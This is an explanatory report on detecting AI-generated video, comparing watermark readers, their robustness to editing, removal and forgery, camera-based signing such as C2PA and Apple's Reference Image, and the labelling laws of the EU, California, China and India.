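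The website accepts images, audio and three video formats (MP4, MOV and WEBM), according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon. The site returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and for video and audio it also shows which segments carry the mark. Google warns that "watermark not detected" doesn't rule out AI, and that in very rare cases the site reports a mark in a file that never had one.

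| Reader | Marks it looks for | Does it take video? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Yes |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI's SynthID marks, plus its signed records | No, only images and audio |
| Meta's reader | Meta's own mark, Content Seal | Yes, up to 50 MB |
| TikTok's reader | Marks and signed records from ByteDance tools such as TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina | Yes, up to 100 MB |

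"Watermark detected" means an AI model probably generated or edited the file. If the television station had used a Google model to put a new background behind the mayor, the site could flag her real interview just as it would flag a clip made entirely from a prompt. Google's Gemini app, which has read SynthID marks in video since December 2025, checks both the pictures and the sound, according to Android Authority's *Is that video fake?* (2025). A mark in the voice-over doesn't show who or what made the pictures.

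OpenAI adds SynthID to its images and audio, but its help page lists no hidden mark for video. The EBU reports that journalists have been checking screenshots from videos instead. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026, about three weeks after closing the Sora app, so Sora clips still in circulation probably don't carry the watermark in their frames.

Meta introduced its public reader in July 2026 with Muse Image, an image generator. Its Content Seal watermark then covered only images, and Meta planned to add it to generated video later, according to NoypiGeeks. The reader also accepts video files, but failing to find a watermark is informative only if the tool that made the video adds Content Seal. TikTok's reader is also a preview, and TikTok acknowledges that it can miss a clip if the watermark has degraded or the clip was made before the watermarks were introduced.

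File size limits can interfere with detection. To fit within Meta's 50 MB limit, a two-minute video can average at most about 3.3 megabits a second, so the user may have to compress it further, which could damage the watermark. Google advises people to upload the best copy they have.

Some generators also put a visible logo on their videos. Viewers can read it without software, but anyone can crop a logo out or paste one onto real footage. Logos can also distort tests of detectors. Wang, Liu and Sun (*RobustSora*, 2025) suspected that detectors might be learning to recognise logos instead of generated video, so they collected 6,500 clips, including generated videos with the logos removed and real videos with fake logos added.

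### What survives ordinary editing

On unedited videos, detectors for the four watermarks in *VideoMarkBench* missed at most 0.5% of marked clips in any group. The marks also survived blurring and the averaging or swapping of neighbouring frames. But REVMark and StegaStamp sometimes failed after compression that left the video looking good, and only Video Seal withstood cropping. Compression removed marks from cartoon-style clips more often than from realistic ones, probably because flat areas of colour have fewer places to hide a pattern.

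The test clips came from older generators, including the first Sora. This matters less than it would for a detector, because a watermark reader checks for the mark rather than for traces of a particular model. A bigger limitation is that Jiang and colleagues applied only one kind of edit at a time.

Fernandez and colleagues combined edits, for example by compressing a video, cropping it and changing its brightness. Video Seal's reader decoded 73% of the bits correctly on average, compared with 99% on unedited video. The best of five rival marks reached 61%, and guessing would give 50%. For a 96-bit message, 73% is about 70 bits, just above the threshold of 67, so many clips would presumably fall below it.

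Meta's public reader also failed on many cropped images. Reuters generated 40 images with Muse Image, and the reader verified all of them. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size, the reader missed 55%, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Meta had said on its website that the tool could identify its images even after cropping. Meta replied that the reader was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the mark.

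With only 40 images, the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The test also used still images, whereas a watermark reader can combine many frames of a video. But crops this heavy are common in video. Cutting a widescreen clip down to a vertical one for a phone, at full height, keeps only 32% of the picture. Video Seal's training crops kept at least 70% of each side, so this crop removes far more of the width than any the networks were trained on.

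SynthID seems to work better on damaged images. Rijo cites a test by Google's researchers in which a version for partner companies identified 99.72% of marked images under the worst-case edits, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method identified 83.37%. Google has not published error rates for the public website or for video. EBU's testers saw SynthID's reader miss a Google-generated image in a photo of a screen. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong flags per million real files, so a platform would probably want a stricter threshold than the one in that test.

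### Deliberate removal and forgery

Someone who wants to deceive can try to remove a watermark from a generated video or add one to a real video. Jiang and colleagues tested both attacks, and the results depended on how much access the attacker had to the watermark reader.

An attacker with a full copy of the reader could both remove and forge all three of the marks that the researchers tried, with changes too small to spoil the picture. Forging took smaller changes than removing. The researchers' explanation is that developers train their networks to keep a mark readable after damage but largely ignore forgery. (They left out VideoShield because testing it needed more memory than they had.)

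An attacker who could only submit videos and see the results could still remove marks, given enough attempts. Attempts to forge marks mostly failed. After 1,000 attempts per video with one method, the readers still accepted almost none of the unmarked videos, and another method either produced no forgery or badly damaged the picture. Forging a mark is harder than removing one because the set of videos that a reader accepts is tiny compared with the set it rejects.

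This gives a company a reason to keep its reader secret and makes it harder to let others check for its watermarks. With the watermarks in these tests, a full copy of the reader helps a forger, whereas a signed record's public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Google therefore lets the public use its reader only through a website or an app, and the website limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. A platform with millions of uploads would need a separate arrangement, such as the higher limits OpenAI offers on application for checking its own marks.

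Gowal and colleagues at Google say that perfect security is impossible and that their work on SynthID concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### The argument that no watermark can be strong

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for that caution. It calls a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output noticeably worse, and proves that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold.

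One is that the attacker can tell whether a changed output answers the prompt as well as the original did. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can turn the original into practically any other good output.

The proof depends on the false alarm rate. An enormous number of good videos could fit a prompt such as "a flooded high street at dawn". A watermark with few false alarms must leave nearly all of them unmarked, or it would flag many videos that its generator never made. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a video, and rejects any that lower the quality, eventually arrives at what is in effect a random good video for the prompt. The chance that it carries the mark is no higher than the false alarm rate. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know what kind of watermark it is.

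Someone removing a watermark doesn't need the result to match the original. A student passing off a generated essay as their own needs only an essay that would get the same grade, and someone faking footage of a flood needs only equally convincing footage. Watermark designers can't rule out this attack by assuming that good answers are scarce, because a prompt with only one good answer would leave no room to hide a mark.

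Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on three text watermarks and brought the evidence for each below a common threshold that allows 5% false alarms. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no clear preference. The researchers also removed two image watermarks. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because better models judge quality better and can make more kinds of change. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) add in *Watermarking in the Sand* that this progress doesn't make marks easier to embed.

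Under the theorem, removal is possible in principle, but it can be harder in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) reports that attacks of this type on text were much less reliable than the theory suggests. The edits took a long time to produce text that differed much from the original, with one tool needing 213 seconds per step, and the models that judged quality misjudged 20% of the edits. Both problems could be worse for video, since a change has to look right across hundreds of frames. But tools tend to get faster and more accurate over time, and the experiments covered only three text watermarks.

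Zhang and colleagues also accept that a weaker watermark can be useful. It survives a defined set of changes, such as compression and light cropping, but not a determined attacker. It can keep generated material out of training data, trace a particular file to its generator, and make deception more expensive or inconvenient. Many people who post generated video aren't trying to hide anything and won't remove the mark, so a watermark reader can also help a platform label their clips with very few false alarms. It helps much less against someone running a fraud or a propaganda campaign.

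### Gaps that a better watermark would not close

Even an unbreakable watermark can't identify video from generators that don't use it, including open-weight models whose users have removed the marking step. Researchers have trained decoders that put a mark in every picture they produce, so there is no separate step to remove, but anyone who has the weights can still change them. Someone who wants to deceive viewers might therefore choose a generator without a watermark rather than attack one. Such generators may produce less convincing video than the best paid services, but the LTX clips that viewers couldn't tell from real footage came from an open-weight model.

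Even when companies add watermarks, each reader recognises only some of them. Google's website doesn't cover ByteDance or Kuaishou, so it should give the same answer for a clip from Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 as for an ordinary phone video. A platform looking for every mark has to use many readers (one test in August 2026 covered thirteen companies' tools), and the false alarms add up. If thirteen independent readers each wrongly flag 0.1% of real videos, together they flag about 1.3%. A shared mark like SynthID reduces this problem, but one successful forgery method could then imitate several companies at once.

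Forgery may be the most serious of these gaps, because a reliable reader makes a forged mark on real footage convincing. Suppose a bystander films police beating a protester, and someone circulates a copy with a forged mark. Anyone who checks that copy with Google's reader, which is almost always right, will be told that AI probably generated or edited it. A police spokesman could then cite that result to dismiss the footage. Removing a mark makes one fake look like most other videos, which have no mark, whereas a forged mark seems to prove that a real event didn't happen. To rebut it, the bystander would need evidence that doesn't depend on the mark, such as the original file from the phone, a record signed by the camera, or another person's video of the same scene.

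## Proving that a person filmed or made a video

Platforms can use detectors, generators' records and watermarks to look for evidence that a model made a video. The opposite strategy is to certify genuine video and treat everything else as unproven. A camera can digitally sign footage as it records, which is evidence of how the footage was made. A person or organisation can also put their name to a video, which is evidence of who is responsible for it but not of how they made it.

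### The case for certifying real video

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued for this strategy in a Threads post around New Year 2026, quoted at length in Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as models improve, and believes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". By a fingerprint he means a signature, not the kind used to recover lost records. Camera makers could sign pictures at capture to start a chain of custody. Quinn (2025) makes the same case for the news-standards body IPTC and describes detection as an arms race with no end in sight.

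The main advantage of signatures is that better generators don't weaken them. A detector trained on last year's models may fail on this year's, but no improvement in picture quality helps anyone sign a file without the private key. Google has adopted a version of this idea. It wants to separate media that come with verifiable proof of how they were made from media that don't, instead of sorting them into "AI" and "not AI" (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*).

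Engadget objects that the plan suits Meta, Instagram's owner, because it hands the work to camera makers, and that Mosseri gave few details of how it would operate at the necessary scale. Mosseri also suggested that creators could show they are real by posting raw, unflattering pictures. Such pictures are poor evidence because a generator can imitate a shaky phone video, and the detectors Liu and colleagues tested made more mistakes on rough-looking footage. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) argues more broadly that provenance can make publishers more accountable, but that people still have to decide what to believe.

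TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025* also hints that the idea is older than the post. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partners began building tools for capturing trustworthy footage about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They approached the big technology companies, including Apple, but were too early.

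### How a camera signs what it records

A signing camera writes a manifest like any other tool, but it keeps the private key in secure hardware and signs each file as soon as it captures it. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a prototype, developed with Canon and Reuters, in which the factory gives each camera its own key. The camera signs each picture's pixels together with details such as the time. Nobody can copy the key out of the chip, so someone who steals the camera can take signed pictures with it but can't use its key in a program to sign generated images.

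Phones need further checks because their owners can install other software. On Google's Pixel 10, a security chip creates the keys. Before Google certifies a key, its servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and that a registered app asked for the key. They also check how recent the phone's security patches are. Under C2PA's rules, certificate authorities record a product's security level in its certificate, so anyone checking a video can tell a well-protected camera from a less protected one.

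A phone at the scene of a disaster may have no signal to reach a time-stamping service. C2PA allows a tool to add the time-stamp later if the certificate hasn't expired. The Pixel 10 can also time-stamp its own photos, using a secure clock that the owner can't change. This works offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

Most footage needs editing before publication, so the editing program has to add its own manifest to the camera's. Google Photos does this for ordinary crops as well as AI edits, according to Google's help page. But if the original has no manifest, the app creates one only when the user saves an AI edit, so a cropped video from an old phone still won't have one.

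Television newsrooms need more changes before they can use C2PA throughout production. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialised news-editing programs don't, and that broadcasters' asset managers, servers and encoders would also have to support it. In September, Sony and Reuters presented a near-live workflow that keeps signed records through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*).

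Another weakness is that most systems sign only the viewable picture, after a modern camera has heavily processed the sensor's data. Apple (2026) points out that an attacker could insert false pixels into the data as it travels from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it. In Apple's Reference Image mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone stores them as a "digital negative". If the owner later wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the data as little as possible, and sign the result.

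Apple's design also establishes a time range in which the photographer took the picture. The phone fetches a signed time token about every 15 minutes and includes the latest one with the picture, which shows that the picture is no older than the token. After the shot, it requests another, which shows that the picture already existed by then. If the last token came at 9:00 and the phone has no signal until 20:00, Apple can prove only that the photographer took the picture between those times.

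### Which devices sign video

Sony was the first company to offer signed records for video. BBC R&D (2025) tested a pre-release version of Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder in an industry project. Sony then extended the feature to several mirrorless and cinema cameras, according to Digital Camera World's *Social feeds are being flooded by AI fakes*. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported in May 2026 that videos from three generations of Pixel phones would soon carry signed records too.

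| Device | Does it sign video? |
|---|---|
| Sony PXW-Z300, FX3, FX30, A1 II and A9 III | Yes, under a feature that Sony announced in 2025 |
| Sony A7R V, A7 IV, A1 and A7S III | Sony scheduled it for late 2025 or after |
| Google Pixel 8, 9 and 10 | Google announced it in May 2026 |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | No, Reference Image is for photographs |
| Nikon Z6III | No, Nikon's signing service was for photographs |

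Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) adds that Instagram will label photos and videos that people shoot with a Pixel's own camera app. Videos from other camera apps may not get the label, even on the same phone.

### Valid signatures on misleading pictures

In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The Z6III can combine two exposures into one picture. The user loaded an unsigned photo from another camera and combined it with a new exposure, and the Z6III signed the result. An AI-generated picture converted to Nikon's raw format could have been signed the same way.

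The fault was in the software that chose what to sign. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Nikon also revoked the certificates it had issued, which cast doubt on pictures that honest photographers had already signed. Apple's system allows a narrower response. According to Gregory, an AI model checks whether each picture's raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors, and if one camera's pictures drift too far from them, Apple can revoke the pictures from that sensor alone.

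Someone can get a valid signature on an AI-generated video without exploiting any fault, by filming a screen. They could generate a clip of a flooded street, play it on a large, sharp monitor in a dark room, and film the monitor with a signing camera. The signature would be valid, and the camera did record the video that day. Filming a screen also defeats time-stamps, because footage of a 2019 flood played on the same monitor would get today's date.

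Gregory says that this attack is common and that specialist capture apps have screened for it for some time, but that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis does. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection on Hacker News and Reddit.

Digital Camera World reports that Sony's signed videos include 3D depth information, which Sony says gives highly accurate verification that the subject really existed. A street has near and far objects, while a monitor is flat, so depth data should expose simple attempts to pass off footage of a monitor as a real scene. But a platform would have to receive the data and check it, and people also have honest reasons to film flat things, such as posters and paintings. Depth data wouldn't reveal that a scene was staged with actors either.

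### Putting a name to a video

A camera's signature doesn't show who was holding the camera. The most familiar evidence of authorship is a verified account. Its badge shows that the account's holder once passed a check, which may have been of a government ID or only of a phone number and a payment. It doesn't show who controls the account now, since people sell accounts and hackers steal them. The badge is also attached to the account, so copies of the video posted elsewhere don't carry it.

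The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) publishes a standard for adding an identity statement to Content Credentials, so that the statement can travel with the file. The person or organisation signs a statement that refers to the file's hash, so nobody can move it to a different video. This proves that the holder of a particular identity certificate signed a statement about this file, but they may have filmed the video, commissioned it or only published it.

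News publishers can have their identities checked by the IPTC, which keeps a list of their certificates. IPTC's *Media Provenance* explains that the organisation vouches only for a publisher's identity, not for the truth of what it publishes. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins with its certificate every day since September 2025, according to the IPTC. The signature proves that a bulletin came from France Télévisions, but it would also cover any AI-generated reconstruction in the bulletin.

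Publishers want such signatures partly because others impersonate them. In April 2022, a fake report with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that had killed 57 people at a station. The BBC's Laura Ellis told IBC, which organises a broadcasting trade show, that all the BBC could do was tweet denials.

*Proof of personhood* tries to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, without revealing the person's name. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, does this by scanning people's irises and giving each person one digital credential. The credential proves that a unique person was once scanned, but its holder can still lend it to someone else or let an AI agent post under it.

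The best evidence of how someone made a video is the material they produced while making it. A filmmaker accused of using AI can provide the unedited footage, including the minutes before and after the published shot, the failed takes and perhaps a second camera's view. An editor or animator can show project files with layers and earlier versions. These files don't prove authorship by themselves, because a person can steal them or generate some of them, but each extra file has to be consistent with the rest, which makes a convincing fake harder to produce. For a video made with AI, the files can also show how much a person contributed, for example by drawing ten keyframes by hand.

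Checking such files takes an expert's time, so a platform could do it for an appeal but not for every upload. The files must also still exist when a dispute starts. After an iPhone owner develops a digital negative, for example, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it.

Of these checks, only evidence of process shows how someone made a video. A doctor with a checked passport, a verified account and an iris credential can pass every identity check and still post a generated clip of a patient's miraculous recovery. Identity checks do make people and publishers more accountable. Limiting each person to one account makes a ban harder to evade, although that person can still post a thousand generated clips. A publisher that signs a fabricated video can't later deny having published it.

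### Signed pictures at Ukraine's public broadcaster

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has combined signing at capture with a publisher's signature, working with BBC R&D and BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) carried the charity's announcement on 20 July. Visitors to Suspilne's website can click a "cr" mark on a picture to see where it came from and whether anyone has edited it.

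The project covers only photographs so far, so it isn't yet a test of signed war footage. Suspilne plans to extend it to audio and video later. BBC Media Action paid for two professional cameras that sign photos and for services that transfer and process the files securely. The certificate authority SSL.com supplied two kinds of certificate for free, one for the C2PA record and one that uses the CAWG standard to name Suspilne as the publisher.

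Viktoriia Murovana, Suspilne's general producer for audiovisual content, said that people could now quickly distinguish the broadcaster's original content from synthetic content. That is true of photos from one of the two cameras, within the limits of any camera signature. For archive pictures or a witness's phone photo, Suspilne's signature shows only that Suspilne published them, so readers still have to trust its journalists to have checked them.

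### What a missing signature is worth

Platforms could identify generated video by its lack of certification only if most real video were certified. Suppose that 20% of uploads are generated, that 2% of human-made videos carry a camera signature, and that no generated video does. Of 10,000 uploads, 2,000 are generated, 160 are human-made and signed, and 7,840 are human-made and unsigned. The chance that an unsigned video is generated is therefore 2,000/9,840, or 20.3%, barely higher than the 20% chance for any upload.

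More generally, if *g* is the share of uploads that are generated and *s* is the share of human-made uploads with a signature, then

P(generated, given no signature) = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*))

| Human-made uploads with a signature | Chance that an unsigned upload is generated |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20.3% |
| 30% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 71.4% |
| 99% | 96.2% |

For an unsigned video to be 90% likely to be AI-generated, about 97% of human-made videos would need a signature when they reached the platform. That would require both enough cameras that sign videos and signatures that survive editing and sharing. If half of all human-made videos came from signing cameras and 60% of those kept their signatures until upload, only 30% of human-made videos would arrive signed.

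Signatures still seem to be rare, at least on images. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026) reports that Uravation, a Japanese company, found C2PA data in 5.8% of 31,734 results from an AI image checker. The 5.8% includes records from AI generators as well as cameras. People also tend to check pictures they already doubt, so the share among ordinary uploads could be quite different. The share for video may also differ.

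A platform can learn far more from finding a camera signature than from finding none. In the same example, suppose one in 1,000 generated videos gets a valid camera signature because someone filmed a screen. The platform would receive 2 of these and 160 genuine signed videos, so a signed video would have a 1.2% chance of being generated. If one in 100 generated videos got a signature this way, the chance would be 11%. More people may bother to film a screen once viewers believe videos that have a camera label.

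A missing signature can also be strong evidence that a video is fake if the supposed source signs nearly everything. Suppose that the BBC signed 95% of its videos and that half of the doubtful clips with a BBC logo were fakes. If signatures always survived reposting, an unsigned clip would be 95% likely to be fake. If reposting removed half of the signatures on genuine clips, the figure would fall to 66%. A publisher can therefore benefit from signing its own videos long before most phones sign video, but only if platforms preserve the signatures.

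### Witnesses, privacy and older phones

A signature can endanger the person who films. A bystander who records police beating a protester may want to prove that the footage is genuine while staying anonymous. Starling Lab's prototype put GPS coordinates in its signed files, which could lead the police to a witness who filmed from a bedroom window. Even without a location, if a camera signs every video with the same key, someone could match the anonymous footage to videos the witness had posted under their own name.

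Google uses each key for only one photo, so that the keys can't link photos from the same phone. Its servers verify the phone without requiring a user account, and Lynch and Hanna say that the servers don't log information, such as IP addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person. Apple puts the same company signature on every Reference Image, so that an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. InfoQ notes developers' concern that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. With either design, the recording itself can still identify the person, for example through a voice or the view from a window.

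Protecting other people in the picture can conflict with proving that it is genuine. If the witness blurs the protester's face, the Reference Image still shows it. The witness must then either publish the unblurred picture or ask people to accept the blurred one without seeing the original. With Content Credentials, an editing program can record that someone blurred part of the picture, and the witness could show the original privately to a newsroom or a court.

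One drawback of anonymity is that a platform can't link two videos from the same phone, so it can't credit a witness for a history of reliable footage or spot someone who films screens every week. It would need an account or a lasting pseudonym to do either, which a witness in a dangerous place may reasonably refuse.

Most people don't own any of the devices in the table above. Google's guarantee also depends on security updates, which some owners will stop getting. Capture apps such as ProofMode can help people with other phones, but a witness has to install the app before the event, and an app can't sign pixels at the sensor.

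A platform that ranked signed videos above unsigned ones would therefore favour people with recent, expensive equipment. Suppose the police in this example had signing cameras and the bystander had a five-year-old phone. Ten carefully chosen seconds from an officer's camera would get the label, but the bystander's full recording would not.

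## What the law requires of generators, platforms and camera makers

Until recently, companies could mostly choose whether to mark generated video, and platforms could choose whether to keep the marks. Laws in the European Union, California, China and India now require much of this. The EU and California rely mainly on the companies that run generators to mark their output. China and India also expect platforms to look for unmarked generated video.

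| Who | EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company offering a generator | Mark output so that software can recognise it, since 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool, since 2 August 2026 |
| Professional who publishes a deepfake | Tell viewers, since 2 August 2026 | No duty |
| Large platform showing other people's videos | No duty | Read, display and keep provenance records, from 1 January 2027 |
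| Site that hosts models for download | No specific duty | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosure, from 1 January 2027 |
| Camera or phone maker | No duty | Record the origin of footage by default on new devices, from 1 January 2028 |

### Marks for software and labels for people

The European Commission's *Article 50* requires *providers*, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, to mark generated or manipulated output in a form that software can read. *Deployers*, who use an AI system professionally, must disclose that any deepfake they publish is generated or manipulated.

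A late amendment, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of generators already on the EU market before 2 August. Providers of generators that entered the market on 2 August had to start at once. The extension didn't cover the disclosure of deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out.

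For video, the Act requires a notice to viewers only if the video is a deepfake, although people often claim that it requires a visible label on all AI content. IP STARS notes that the providers' duty includes no express requirement for a mark that people can perceive. A generated cartoon, for example, needs a machine-readable mark but no visible label. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that viewers must be able to notice a deepfake disclosure without using any tool, so a broadcaster that publishes a deepfake can't rely on the generator's hidden mark.

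The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, which covers much more than face swaps. The Commission's non-binding Guidelines on the Act interpret "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can therefore qualify. A generated video of a flood in an invented but ordinary-looking town presumably could too.

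The duty to disclose also depends on what the audience expects. In a feature film, a generated background probably needs no disclosure, but a generated actor does. An advertiser can put a real product in front of a generated background without a label, but not use AI to make the product look better than it is. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical have a lighter duty, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work.

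The mayor's interview could require a mark from the tool's provider but no disclosure by the station. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the Guidelines and the Code of Practice, lists obscuring a background as standard editing, which needs no mark, while replacing objects and making composite videos do need one. The provider of the tool that put a city view behind the mayor would therefore probably have to mark the result. The station would also have to tell viewers only if the new background made the video falsely appear authentic. A city view might be too minor a change to count, but a flooded street almost certainly wouldn't be.

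Two large groups have no duty to disclose. People who generate deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media are outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from the activity or do it as part of their work. A hobbyist's fake flood can therefore reach ten million viewers without breaking Article 50. Platforms that only distribute other people's videos are not deployers either, and Reed Smith adds that displaying a label doesn't make them deployers. (The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists marking deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce risks.)

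The disclosure duty also doesn't apply to video generated before 2 August 2026. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April, so nobody has to label the clips people made with it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but leaves the choice of technique to the provider. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, and companies that sign its section for providers agree to attach digitally signed, time-stamped metadata to a video and to put a hidden watermark in the picture or sound. Using both is not a general legal requirement, because the Guidelines would accept a single technique if it met the legal standard.

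Signatories must also offer a free tool for checking content that shows whether each result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. By 2 February 2027, they must have a way for their detection systems to work together, so platforms may not need to run a separate reader for every company. They may retire a tool only if its replacement works at least as well and still reads the older marks. That rule would help when a company replaces a model, but it seems hard to enforce against a company that goes out of business.

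The section for deployers covers labels. A deepfake video should show the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. A notice that appears only in the end credits is too late, because the Act requires disclosure by the time viewers first see the content.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in July. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough, and they may get more requests for information.

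According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least one section by 18 November, and 103 had signed the one for providers. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the list doesn't include ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba, Tencent, Runway, xAI or Lightricks. Of the seven video models that Shykula and colleagues tested on viewers, only Google's Veo 3.1 came from a signatory.

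The companies that have not signed must still obey the Act if they offer their generators in the EU, and some already mark their output. Their absence matters more for the shared checking system due in February, because if it covers only signatories, platforms will still need other ways to recognise clips from many of the leading video generators.

### California's rewritten law

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on 2 August 2026. A new law, SB 1000, changed it substantially with immediate effect on 30 September, so many summaries from the summer are out of date.

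The original act applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, and it required their makers to give users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 removed both provisions, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, so the act now applies to any generator that the public can use in California. The legislature's findings, in the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), include a concern that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust.

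Each generated or altered video must carry a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must also state whether the system created or altered the content. If the provider must specify which, a checker could distinguish a clip made entirely from a prompt from a real interview with a new background. Minor changes, such as cropping or colour correction, don't require a disclosure.

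The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but only as far as is technically feasible. Ordinary re-encoding can strip a signed record, and Zhang and colleagues argued that a determined attacker can in principle remove any watermark. A company whose disclosure was removed could therefore argue that nothing better was feasible, and a court would have to decide how much effort the law requires.

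Providers must also offer a free tool that accepts uploads or links and that other software can use. SB 1000 calls it a "disclosure verification tool" instead of an "AI detection tool", a better name for software that reads a company's own marks. Providers can now meet this duty by sending users to someone else's compatible tool.

The penalty under California's act is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. Only public authorities can sue under the act, not individuals, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). In the EU, fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with allowance for smaller companies.

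### Platforms in 2027 and cameras in 2028

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms and camera makers. A later law, AB 2713, rewrote the platform duties, which start on 1 January 2027 and apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users.

Under the text of AB 2713 published by CalMatters (2026), these platforms must check each item for provenance data. They must show users whether that data identifies the item as generated, substantially altered or captured by a camera, and let them inspect the details. As far as is technically feasible, they also must not knowingly strip the data from uploads or downloads, which is one of the main ways Content Credentials are lost.

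AB 853 originally required an interface that reliably indicated that "the content was generated or substantially altered". Under AB 2713, the interface must reliably indicate how the provenance data identifies the content. The platform therefore has to report the record accurately, but doesn't have to establish that it is true. If someone attaches a false record to real footage, the platform could repeat the false statement and still comply.

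These duties apply only to provenance data that follows or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but it is less clear whether a platform would have to look for a company's proprietary watermark. A platform that finds no provenance data doesn't have to run a detector or ask the uploader anything.

The camera rules cover devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028, including phones and voice recorders. Manufacturers must let users include a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device, and the date and time, and must turn this option on by default. Users can therefore turn it off, and the record doesn't have to contain a name or location. The act doesn't expressly require the camera to sign the record in secure hardware. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible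 and consistent with accepted standards.

These rules could eventually make camera records common enough that a video without one would be suspicious, but probably not soon. People keep phones and cameras for years, and devices on sale before 2028 don't have to change.

### China and India ask platforms to look for unmarked video

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate realistic video must put a visible label on it and add a record to the file's metadata. Platforms then have to check uploads and choose among three kinds of notice:

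- If the metadata identifies a video as generated, the platform labels it as generated.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the uploader declares that the video is generated, the label warns that it may be.
- If the platform finds neither, but detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it labels the video as suspected AI content.

The measures also prohibit maliciously removing, altering, hiding or forging labels. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a record of the request for at least six months.

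India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Social networks with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content prominently. A platform that knowingly fails to act can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Services that generate synthetic content must label it and, where feasible, add a lasting record of its origin.

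China's and India's rules can cover a video even if its maker has deleted every mark, unlike Article 50's marking duty and California's platform rules. But they then depend on detectors. If 1% of uploads were generated and a platform put a "suspected" label on everything flagged by the detector in the earlier example, about seven in ten of the labelled videos would not be generated. China's use of the more cautious "suspected" in these cases is sensible, although viewers may not notice the difference between that and "generated".

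### The August test and the December deadline

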